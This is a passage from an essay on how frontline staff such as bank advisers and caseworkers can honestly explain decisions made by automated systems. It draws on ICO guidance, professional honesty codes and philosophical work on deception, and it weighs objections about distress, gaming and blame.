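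The guidance is weaker on how staff should find reasons. ICO's *Task 5* tells organisations to train staff to offer "well-founded arguments justifying the outcome", and ICO's *Task 4* asks staff to recognise the factors "they see as legitimate determinants" of it. This works for the home-care caseworker because she is still deciding, so the arguments that persuade her become the actual grounds. The bank adviser has nothing left to decide. If she looked for a well-founded argument for the refusal, she would probably find one, but it might have nothing to do with what the program did. The ICO intends this training for decisions in which people are meaningfully involved, which avoids the worst of the problem. But its own recruitment findings show that organisations tend to overstate that involvement.

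The 2026 draft comes closer to requiring the actual grounds. An organisation must give information about the particular decision, not just repeat its privacy notice. The ICO recommends saying which factors contributed and whether another organisation's data influenced the result. It also advises using a system that records the key decision points, and telling people how to challenge the decision when they receive it. A bank that followed this advice would give its adviser most of what she needed for the second conversation.

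All this guidance is addressed to organisations. Many frontline workers also have honesty rules of their own, and the PHG Foundation's *ICO Project ExplAIn*, a health policy organisation's response to the draft of the Turing guidance, asked the ICO to give such rules more weight. The rules differ in how much they cover:

- **Social work.** The British Association of Social Workers' code of ethics tells members to explain their decisions clearly and not to deceive or manipulate the people who use their services. Social Work England's standards also require them to document how they arrive at decisions.
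- **Nursing.** The Nursing and Midwifery Council's code requires nurses to be open and candid about all aspects of care, including mistakes.
- **Banking.** The FCA's conduct rules require bank staff to act with integrity, and its handbook gives misleading a client "by act or omission" as an example of a breach.
- **Government.** The UK's Civil Service Code forbids officials to deceive or knowingly mislead ministers, Parliament or others. This covers civil servants who answer the phone in a benefits office.

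These rules mostly fit Saul's view, because they forbid deceiving people as well as lying to them. They are less help against indifference, since a rule against knowingly misleading someone does not cover an adviser who never checked. The General Medical Council's *Good medical practice* (2024) handles this better. Doctors must not give false or misleading information or deliberately leave out relevant information, and they must take reasonable steps to check that what they say is accurate. An employer could copy that last duty into a call-centre script unchanged.

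A professional code also gives a worker grounds to refuse to pass on her employer's false explanation. A social worker can say that reading it out would break her profession's rules. Bank advisers can cite the regulator's rules, but staff at a private call centre may have only their contract.

### What candour costs

Someone who has just lost her benefits may be in no state to hear about scores and comparison groups. *AI Update* (Young, Hansen and colleagues, 2019), a lawyers' summary of the interim report from the ICO's project, mentions the worry that people may receive explanations when they cannot take them in. Kind people have long used this as a reason for saying something false. Saul discusses a dying woman who asks her doctor how her son is. The doctor saw him the day before, when he was well, and knows that he has since been killed. The doctor could truthfully answer, "I saw him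 yesterday and he was fine," but this would deceive her.

If the doctor is right to deceive the woman, it is surely because she is about to die and can do nothing with the truth. A refused claimant can do a good deal with it, and she usually has a deadline to act. Bok also warned that people who deceive the sick tend to exaggerate the harm of honesty. She cited surveys in which most doctors said they would not tell a patient about a fatal illness and most people said they would want to know.

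A worker can be candid without saying everything at once. British guidance on what to say when care goes wrong tells doctors and nurses to let patients choose not to hear every detail, and to have someone there to support them. A caseworker can offer a claimant a similar choice: "I can explain how this happened now, or I can write it down and phone you on Thursday." But even if the claimant wants to hear nothing else, she should leave with the appeal deadline and how to appeal on paper, because a later explanation may be useless if she misses the chance to appeal.

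The second objection is that candid explanations teach people to cheat. An applicant who learns that the minimum income is £25,000 may write £25,000 on the next form. This is a problem when nobody checks the figure, and the simplest answer is to ask for payslips. It is also reasonable for a tax office not to tell someone why it chose their return for a fraud check while the check is going on. The ICO accepts that employers need not tell job candidates anything that would let them "game the system". These are reasons to say less, and a worker can do so truthfully by saying "I'm not allowed to tell you what led to the check". A made-up reason protects the system no better, and it leads honest people to fix the wrong thing.

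The objection about blame is the most serious. The bank adviser already has to answer for decisions she did not make, while the people who bought her employer's program don't have to face the customer. Asking her to be candid as well may look like another burden. If she admits to an angry customer that she doesn't know how the program works, the customer may conclude that she is incompetent. Her manager may think so too, or may discipline her for departing from the script.

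Candour is easier for her than the present arrangement in one respect, since she no longer has to give an explanation she doesn't have. But the rest of the objection stands, because nearly all the better wordings in the table depend on something only the employer can provide, such as a record of who reviewed the case or a limit she can look up. Lee and colleagues recommend explanations designed for staff to pass on to customers, and a way for staff to add circumstances the system missed. They also suggest that organisations decide, before introducing a system, who will be accountable for its outputs and what workers will need as a result.

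Even "I'll send them your question today" is true only if the question gets there and someone replies. A bank could check this by having an employee pose as a customer at its branches, ask why the program refused him, and see how long the answer takes.
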